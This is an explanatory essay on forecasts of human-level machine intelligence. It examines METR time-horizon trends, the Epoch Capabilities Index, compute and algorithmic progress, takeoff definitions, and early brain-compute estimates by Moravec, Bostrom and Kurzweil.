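# Benchmark trends, hardware and algorithms in the case for rapid human-level machine intelligence

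## The claim and the form of the arguments for it

Human-level machine intelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. None exists yet, but many of the people who build or study AI expect it soon, and their forecasts have moved sharply earlier in the past few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects these forecasts. In a 2022 poll by Katja Grace and co-workers, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060; a year later the date was 2047. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's question sets a lower bar than most definitions do. Company heads tend to predict earlier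 dates. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an introduction to the subject from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, includes several such predictions, among them a June 2026 remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that human-level AI was only a few years off.

Most writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not all define it the same way. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the term for systems at roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. The choice of definition can affect a forecast more than any evidence. The researchers who answered 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task answered 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines.

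### Arrival and takeoff

Two claims are often made together. The first is that human-level machine intelligence will arrive soon. The second, which the field calls takeoff, is that machines will pass quickly from human level to far above it. A person can hold either claim without the other, since the first is about when machines reach human level and the second is about how long they then take to go far beyond it.

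Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the combined claim into three steps. He wrote "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for machines at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The steps are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Each step needs its own support. For the first, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people will one day be able to emulate it. This argument has no bearing on how fast AI+ turns into AI++. For the step to AI++, he relied on the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would design better machines than people can. Good's reasoning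 is conditional and so yields no date, although Good did offer one, the year 2000.

A belief about when human-level AI will arrive does not settle how quickly AI will improve afterwards. Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, yet he thought it not unreasonable to expect the later steps to take only years. Others hold the reverse, expecting an early arrival and slower progress after it. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" view, on which a decade or more might separate AI that fully automates research from AI that far exceeds people, because hardware, data or new ideas run short. They also point out that reaching AGI early does not imply a sudden jump afterwards.

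A decade of rising test scores is evidence of how far machines are below human level and how fast they are closing the gap. A forecaster who extends the trend past human level needs some other reason to think progress there will be at least as fast, because the scores cover only the progress toward that level. The exception is evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. Such a speedup would make human-level AI arrive sooner, and it would also be an early sign of the process that takeoff depends on.

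"Quickly" is no better defined than "human-level". The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff as the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and called minutes to days fast and decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth, and called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates 1.5 years at full speed between two milestones it defined: the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI could automate coding and still fall short of people at other tasks, so some of the 1.5 years is spent reaching human level and the rest is takeoff.

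### Benchmarks, compute and algorithms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. MMLU, a well-known example, tests knowledge across dozens of academic and professional subjects. GPT-3 got about 44 percent right in 2020, several models had passed 86 percent by 2024, and human experts score around 90. Once the best models score near the maximum, a test like this can no longer measure further improvement. Partly for that reason, many forecasters now prefer to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability.

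Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. A modern model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software gives the network a piece of data, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to make the next prediction closer, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of data. Each repetition requires calculation, so more compute lets a developer use more parameters and more data. 80,000 Hours reports that each tenfold increase in compute has so far brought a steady gain across many benchmarks. Training compute has grown more than fourfold a year because companies are spending more on it and chips are improving.

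Algorithms are procedures, such as the design of the network and the rule for adjusting its parameters. Better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute, and researchers measure algorithmic progress by that saving. In 2012 a model named AlexNet set a new standard in image recognition. According to figures that Genewein and colleagues cite, the compute needed to match it has since fallen about threefold a year. If developers have four times as much compute each year and can do three times as much with each unit, the effect is the same as having twelve times as much compute, and this product is called effective compute. Genewein and colleagues put its growth at about tenfold a year, a deliberately conservative figure towards the low end of published estimates.

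### Rate, continuation and threshold

Nearly every argument that human-level machine intelligence will arrive early rests on the same three premises: some quantity has been growing at a certain rate (the rate premise), it will keep growing at that rate for long enough (the continuation premise), and some value of it corresponds to human level (the threshold premise). If all three are true, the number of years left is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) still to go, divided by the number gained each year.

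Suppose the gap is three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000. At growth of 10 times a year, closing it takes 3 years. At 3 times a year, it takes about 6.3 years, because each year covers only 0.48 of an order of magnitude (the base-ten logarithm of 3). Now suppose the estimate of the threshold is two orders of magnitude too high or too low.

| Gap to the threshold | Growth of 10 times a year | Growth of 3 times a year |
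|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 5 years | 10.5 years |

A hundredfold error in estimating where human level lies moves the forecast date by only 2 years under fast growth, compared with 4.2 years under slow growth. Forecasters who trust the fast rate therefore need a less precise estimate of the threshold. If the continuation premise is false and growth is slower, human-level machine intelligence arrives later and any error about the threshold shifts the date by more.

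Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published a forecast of this kind for the AI Futures Project in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from it, so that zero means no help, and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

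The forecast date depends more on the present uplift than on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median figure in the group's fuller model, delays the date by less than four months. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which it believes is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed by their employer, gave answers that average 4. The calculation puts the Automated Coder around May 2029 if the present uplift is 1.2, and around September 2027 if it is 4.

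### Where the guess goes

The uplift forecast has a comparatively well-established threshold but an uncertain starting point. For other quantities, the starting point is better established than the threshold, so the choice of quantity largely determines which premise the forecaster has to guess.

For test scores, the rate of improvement is on record and even a human score is available, but nobody has measured whether a machine that matches experts on the test can do the experts' work. The claim that a given score corresponds to human-level ability is therefore a guess. Task length shows the same weakness more clearly. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, after METR had revised its data and tested new models. In the same update he cut the horizon he thought an Automated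 Coder would need from three years to one, which on a plain exponential brings the date forward by about six months. This second revision may have been sensible, but he made it because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because of METR's data. By August Lifland and colleagues were writing that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, in which case no date follows from the trend, however well METR measures it.

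Compute is a physical quantity with a well-documented history, but the threshold for human-level intelligence has to be estimated separately, typically from how much calculation the brain performs. Sarma and colleagues note that these estimates differ by orders of magnitude and that modest changes in them can shift a forecast by decades. They add that forecasters assume the link between brain-sized compute and general intelligence and have not demonstrated it.

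Revenue shows the contrast most clearly. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI companies earn about $100 billion a year and finds that their revenue has more than tripled annually for over four years. At that pace it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, which might indicate something close to AGI. Revenue is among the most reliably measured quantities in this field, but 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the $10 trillion threshold is an order-of-magnitude guess, chosen because $1 trillion seemed too low and $100 trillion, near the output of the whole world, seemed too high. If revenue triples each year, a tenfold change in the threshold moves the projected date by 2.1 years.

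Lifland and colleagues compared forecasts from time horizon, uplift and revenue, and found it somewhat encouraging that all three gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The agreement does provide some support, since the growth rates come from different data. But it is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts, because the same few people judged the thresholds and used each quantity to set the same number in a single model, the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires.

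### Trends and mechanisms

People who distrust benchmark curves often say that the case for the early arrival of human-level machine intelligence rests on firmer arguments. They are distinguishing trend extrapolation, which extends a quantity's past growth without modelling its causes, from mechanistic arguments, which derive the forecast from a model of what drives progress, such as compute, algorithms or research effort. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) made nearly the same distinction between causal and non-causal models. Their example of a successful non-causal model was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

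That example does not fit neatly into the division, because Moore's law is also an input to causal models. Armstrong and colleagues note that the inventor Ray Kurzweil used it in his causal model of the approach to superintelligence. The same overlap appears in the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and human researchers checked it. The review sorts quantitative forecasting into expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-centric models and trend extrapolation. It describes compute-centric models as having "mechanistic structure" and puts the growth of training compute under trend extrapolation. Yet a compute-centric model cannot produce a date until someone extends the compute trend. The review reports that later analysts put newer trend data into such models, leaving the mechanism unchanged, and got central estimates around 2030 where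 the older data gave 2040.

A mechanism explains why a trend holds and gives some idea of when it should break. Armstrong and colleagues found non-causal models hard to test because nothing in the curve shows what it depends on. They proposed imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still have held. Moore's law did fairly well on this test, assuming a functioning technological civilisation and perhaps a free market.

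The causes of growth in compute are known, and some have foreseeable limits. Part of the recent growth came from AI chips taking a larger share of the most advanced chip production. 80,000 Hours puts that share at about half already, so it can double only once more before further growth requires new factories. A plot of FLOP against time does not show that limit approaching. In the earlier example of a three-order gap, if compute grows 10 times a year for two years and then 3 times a year, the last order takes 2.1 years and arrival moves from 3 years to 4.1. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made a similar correction in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found progress running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, their group's earlier scenario, calculated the dates this implied, and then adjusted them because they expected growth in training compute and in the research workforce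 to slow.

A mechanistic model can also predict faster progress than simple extrapolation does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when AI will outperform the best human researchers at AI research. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their mechanistic model, fitted to the latest estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress, gave a median of February 2027, partly because it includes the further speed-up from AI that helps to build AI. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the same model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now inferred. The mechanism did not make the earlier forecast accurate, but it gave the forecasters specific assumptions to re-examine.

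The argument is weakest in the step from compute to ability. In 2010 Chalmers rejected hardware trends as a guide to when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, because he thought the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. Researchers have since measured steady gains in algorithmic efficiency, which answers part of the objection. But they can measure those gains only at levels of performance that some model has already reached, and no model has reached human level across the board. Genewein and colleagues therefore treat future compute as fairly predictable, but leave open how much ability it will produce. If effective compute grows exponentially, ability will also grow exponentially if it rises in proportion to that compute, but only linearly if each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last.

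## The argument from trends in measured ability

The main appeal of extending trends in measured ability is that the forecaster does not need to know how much ability a given amount of compute will produce. Compute, spending and research effort matter only for what they enable models to do, and a good test measures that directly. The forecaster also needs no theory of intelligence.

The record of test results now spans several changes in how developers build models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned only by predicting the next piece of text. Today's models also go through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the attempts that succeed, and they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Anyone building a mechanistic forecast in 2019 would have had to anticipate those changes, but someone extrapolating from test results would not, because the results kept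 improving as the methods changed. Defenders of trend extrapolation take this as evidence that when one method stops producing gains, developers tend to find another.

Forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon more often than any other series. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes the AI Futures Project calling the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". One advantage is that task length, unlike a test score, has no maximum.

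### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

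METR then hired professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average and recorded how long each successful attempt took. A task's length is the geometric mean of those times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary mean. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timings.

Next, each model attempted each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR scored each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, it set the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

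For each model, METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a person. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A ratio of five implies a β of about 0.86, at which a model with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds on about 88% of 12-minute tasks and 12% of 20-hour tasks.

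Finally, METR plotted the horizons of the frontier models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitted a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have even odds on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length also has to come from a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because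 a thousand people could do them at once.

### From seven months to under four

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. This is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in about six years. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

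The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon and leaves the slope of the trend about the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, an untested possibility that could change the slope too.

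Kwa and colleagues had noticed that o3 lay above the long-run trend line, which suggested faster growth since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) strengthened that suggestion. METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and remeasured 14 models.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
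| March 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166 to 240) |
| Original tasks, later models added | since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) |
| Original tasks | since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | recent frontier models | about 110 days (3.6 months) |

The change from 165 to 131 days came mainly from the new task set, since the models were largely the same. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set better but thinks its tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which would affect the trend.

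During 2026, models' abilities began to exceed what METR's tasks could reliably measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set contained few long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish work that takes a person about a week. The doubling time was about 3.6 months.

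The 110-day doubling time is just over half the original seven months. The update is evidence that the fast rate has lasted, at least for tasks up to a working week long. It does not show that growth sped up again during 2026, because 110 days falls between the two recent estimates that METR published in January.

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. GPT-4 had a time horizon of under four minutes on the new tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of an hour, so models crossed this easy stretch during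 the years when growth seemed to speed up. The easy stretch cannot explain the growth from an hour to a working week.

The choice of success rate also affects the measured trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put recent growth in the 50% horizon at about tenfold a year. Readers replied that growth in the 80% horizon was less dramatic, with Opus 4.6 roughly on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. The two measures had previously risen together, so the readers suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

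### One scale for many benchmarks

METR's tasks are only one set, and mostly software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts many benchmarks on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

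score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. C and D affect scores only through their difference, so the zero point is arbitrary, and they set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

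GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of 17 percent and GPT-5 a score of 93 percent. If the difficulty were 4, both would score under 1 percent, so the benchmark would not distinguish them. Linking easy benchmarks to hard ones keeps the differences between models measurable over many years.

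The formula contains neither dates nor compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily. Ho and colleagues still found that the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line, gaining 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also found that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, doubling it about every four months. Small errors in the rate compound, so after three years the two ends of the interval lead to time horizons that differ by a factor of about eleven.

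The published index applies the same method to newer data and uses a scale with larger numbers, on which GPT-5 scores about 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These overall scores hide some differences between subjects, since Astra scores 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

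Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up since 2023 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of results. They found strong evidence of acceleration on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines described the data best overall, one for reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

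This supports METR's finding, but the two measures are not fully independent. They draw on similar skills, mainly programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reward correct ones during training. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have trained less for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

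The results also qualify the claim that the trend has held through changes of method, because progress continued when reasoning models arrived but at a different rate. A forecaster therefore has to decide which years to extrapolate from, and the trend line does not show whether the next change of method will speed up or slow down progress.

### Extending the line

Kwa and colleagues chose a working month, 167 hours, as the target for their extrapolation. New employees take roughly that long to learn a job and start producing value, so a model with a one-month horizon might also be able to learn a job. They also cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month would surpass people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Ngo was referring to all kinds of work, but METR's month covers only software and research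 tasks. The long-run trend gave a central date of mid-2029 for reaching the one-month horizon.

The calculation now starts from a much longer horizon. Going from a working week of about 40 hours to 167 hours is a 4.2-fold increase, or 2.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 7 months from November 2026, until mid-2027. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, it takes about 14 months, until early 2028. A stricter target would take longer to reach. The table assumes that the 80% horizon remains one fifth of the 50% horizon.

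| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Working month, 80% success | 4.4 | 16 months | 31 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Working year, 80% success | 8.0 | 29 months | 56 months |

Changing the target from a month at 50% to a year at 80% adds almost two years even at the fast rate. Both targets are defensible, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo settled on a year as the horizon for an Automated Coder. The starting point is also uncertain. If the true horizon today is 16 hours instead of 40, every target takes another 1.3 doublings to reach, or about five months at the fast rate.

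*METR Time Horizons* concludes that either models can do very well on these benchmarks without reaching human-level machine intelligence, or the fast pace is temporary, or human-level machine intelligence will arrive in the late 2020s. The essay favoured the second possibility, with a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, arguing that developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. METR had found no slowdown by November 2026, though one could still appear before the end of 2027.

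Even a return to the old rate would not undo the recent gains. According to the essay, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven makes models' horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. At the old rate, that extra tenfold increase would have taken two more years. Cotra calculated that the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026, about half of what METR has now measured.

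### Growth faster than exponential

All of these calculations assume exponential growth, which some forecasters think cannot continue all the way to human level. A person with the right skills can complete a task of almost any length, given enough time, so an AI at least as good as people at every task would not fall behind them at any task length. Kwa and colleagues note that such a system could technically have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if human-level machine intelligence ever arrives, the horizon must grow faster than any exponential at some point before then.

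There is a plausible reason this would happen. A person who can carry out a one-week project needs many new skills to run a one-year project, such as planning, keeping records and noticing that an approach has failed, but few more to run a two-year one. If the same is true of AI, each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the one before.

In a simple version, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less than the one before, the durations are 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 months and so on. This endless series sums to 3.6 divided by 0.1, or 36 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The next table compares different assumptions, all starting from a horizon of 40 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months. A career here means 80,000 hours, or 40 working years.

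| Each doubling, compared with the last | Working year | Career | No finite limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 26 months | 66 months | never |
| The same (exponential) | 20 months | 39 months | never |
| 5% shorter | 18 months | 31 months | 72 months |
| 10% shorter | 16 months | 25 months | 36 months |
| 20% shorter | 13 months | 16 months | 18 months |

The assumption only modestly changes the forecast date for a working-year horizon, but it greatly changes the dates for longer horizons. If a forecaster requires an unlimited horizon, the forecast ranges from a year and a half to never, depending on a percentage that nobody has measured.

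More data will settle the question only slowly. A year from now, horizons would be about 1.4 times as long under the 10-percent-shorter assumption as under the exponential, a gap smaller than the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler thought possible in any horizon. Forecasters would need several years of data to tell the curves apart, and by then the faster one would already have reached its limit.

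The evidence so far does not favour a continuous speed-up. METR reports that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. With later data, Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted well, but a pair of straight lines, representing a single change of pace when reasoning models arrived, did best overall. Fithian found that above 30 minutes, a task's difficulty for AI rises by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of its length. If later doublings got easier because long tasks required fewer new skills, this increase should shrink, although it might start to do so only beyond the longest tasks in that data.

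The argument also assumes that a human-level machine would have an infinite horizon, which may be false. On METR's longer task sets, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. A system as reliable as those people might fail more than half the time on sufficiently long tasks. It would then have a finite horizon by METR's measure, but would still be human-level under a definition that compares machines with people. The argument is sound under the more demanding standard that a machine must complete everything people can ever complete.

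Even if the premise is true, it doesn't determine when the acceleration must start. Growth could remain exponential until horizons reached decades. At the recent rate, exponential growth alone takes the horizon past the length of a human career in 2030, so a forecaster who trusts that rate hardly needs to assume anything faster. At seven months per doubling, that happens in 2033. Faster-than-exponential growth matters most to people who expect the old, slower rate to return, or who think automating research requires a horizon far longer than a career.

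Some forecasters expect acceleration from a different cause, AI systems speeding up the research that improves them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that if this speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on the compounding as well as on a trend, so past horizons cannot confirm it.

### Benchmarks plus gaps

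A forecaster can start from a benchmark that models are about to master instead of asking what horizon amounts to human level. The next steps are to list everything that would still separate the models from automating AI research and estimate how long each gap would take to close, which gives a date. The timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 used this method. It started from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems that METR also includes in its tasks, and ended with an AI that could do all the coding of the best engineer at a leading AI company, much faster and at lower cost.

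The gaps were differences between a test problem and an engineer's job. Real projects last longer than eight hours, involve much larger bodies of code, and often have no score showing whether the work is going well. An engineer may also run several connected projects and needs skills specific to frontier AI development. The AI must be cheap and fast enough to use widely. Finally, the forecasters made an allowance for obstacles they had not identified.

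METR's results allow a rough estimate of how long it would take to close some gaps of this kind, such as unfamiliarity with a particular body of code. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from METR's own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The AI models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, so a model may need a horizon of 5 to 18 hours to do what a maintainer does in an hour. Closing that gap through longer horizons alone would take 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months at the recent rate. By the same method, raising reliability from 50 to 80 percent would take a further 7 to 9 months.

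These conversions assume that performance on the harder version of the work improves as fast as performance on the test. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this. They rated tasks for "messiness", which covers features such as novelty, limited resources and changing surroundings. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. If that continues, messiness will delay automation but not prevent it. However, even the messier tasks in the set were tidier than most real work, and METR found that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

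Adding up the times needed to close each gap can give a date that is too late, because developers work on reliability, memory and cost at the same time, and one advance may help with all three. If the gaps close in parallel, the date depends only on the one that takes longest. Adding up the most likely times can also give a date that is too early. A gap that will probably take six months to close might take five years, but it can close at most six months early. With several such gaps, there is a considerable chance that at least one causes a long delay. Forecasters handle this by giving each gap a range of possible times and simulating the total thousands of times, but they still choose the ranges by judgement.

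The method is more informative than a single threshold because other people can dispute each estimate separately and use later evidence to see which gaps have closed. By November 2026 models had gone well beyond eight-hour tasks, so the gap in project length was much narrower. The gap in work without a checkable answer had not closed. Faisal reports that no model met the required standard on METR's judgement-heavy tasks.

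## The argument from the computing power of the brain

Anyone who extrapolates test results has to guess which score or task length amounts to human level. An older argument takes its threshold from biology. The human brain produces human intelligence, so the amount of computation it performs must be enough to do so. A machine that can perform the same amount should be able to match a person, once someone finds the right software. The forecaster estimates the brain's computing power, extends the trend in computer hardware until it reaches that figure, and reads off the year.

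That year is only when the hardware will exist. A forecaster who treats it as the date for human-level machine intelligence also has to believe that the software will be ready by then or soon after.

### Early estimates and dates

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, neural tissue whose function robot-vision engineers already knew how to imitate. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each marking an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and processes about ten images a second. A computer program needs roughly 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion instructions a second for the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions a second.

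Moravec checked this estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about one thirtieth of the brain's estimated computing power when playing chess. The two were nearly equal as players, so the estimate fits if Kasparov's brain could apply a thirtieth of its capacity to the game. But Moravec's only support for that fraction was that it seemed plausible, and a different fraction would have supported a different estimate.

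The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the target. Moravec expected their owners to keep using them for physics and thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when the hardware cost about $1,000. If the price trend continued, hardware would reach that price in the 2020s.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had risen over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled a figure of 10^12 from the early 1970s, based on counting the brain's switching operations. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. Because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, he scaled up by volume instead and got 10^14. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold revision moves the date when computers match the brain by only 3.3 years.

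Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence*, estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^17 operations a second by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He treated this as an upper figure and Moravec's 10^14 as a lower one, since the brain may use many neurons to do what a program could do with far fewer operations. Using Moore's law, he projected that the first supercomputer would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper between 2015 and 2024. For the software, he made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning methods well enough by about 2012.

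Kurzweil's estimate in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lay between the two. Elhefnawy (2022) gives it as tens of quadrillions of calculations a second, or roughly 10^16. Kurzweil reached it by scaling up from simulations of particular brain regions, including those that process sound. He predicted human-level AI for 2029.

The hardware forecasts were good. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer had passed the upper one by 2020. By then a $10,000 graphics chip could do up to 10^14 operations a second, so a tenfold fall in price over the next decade would meet Moravec's date too. But no human-level machine appeared when supercomputers passed either figure. In 2008 Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50 percent.

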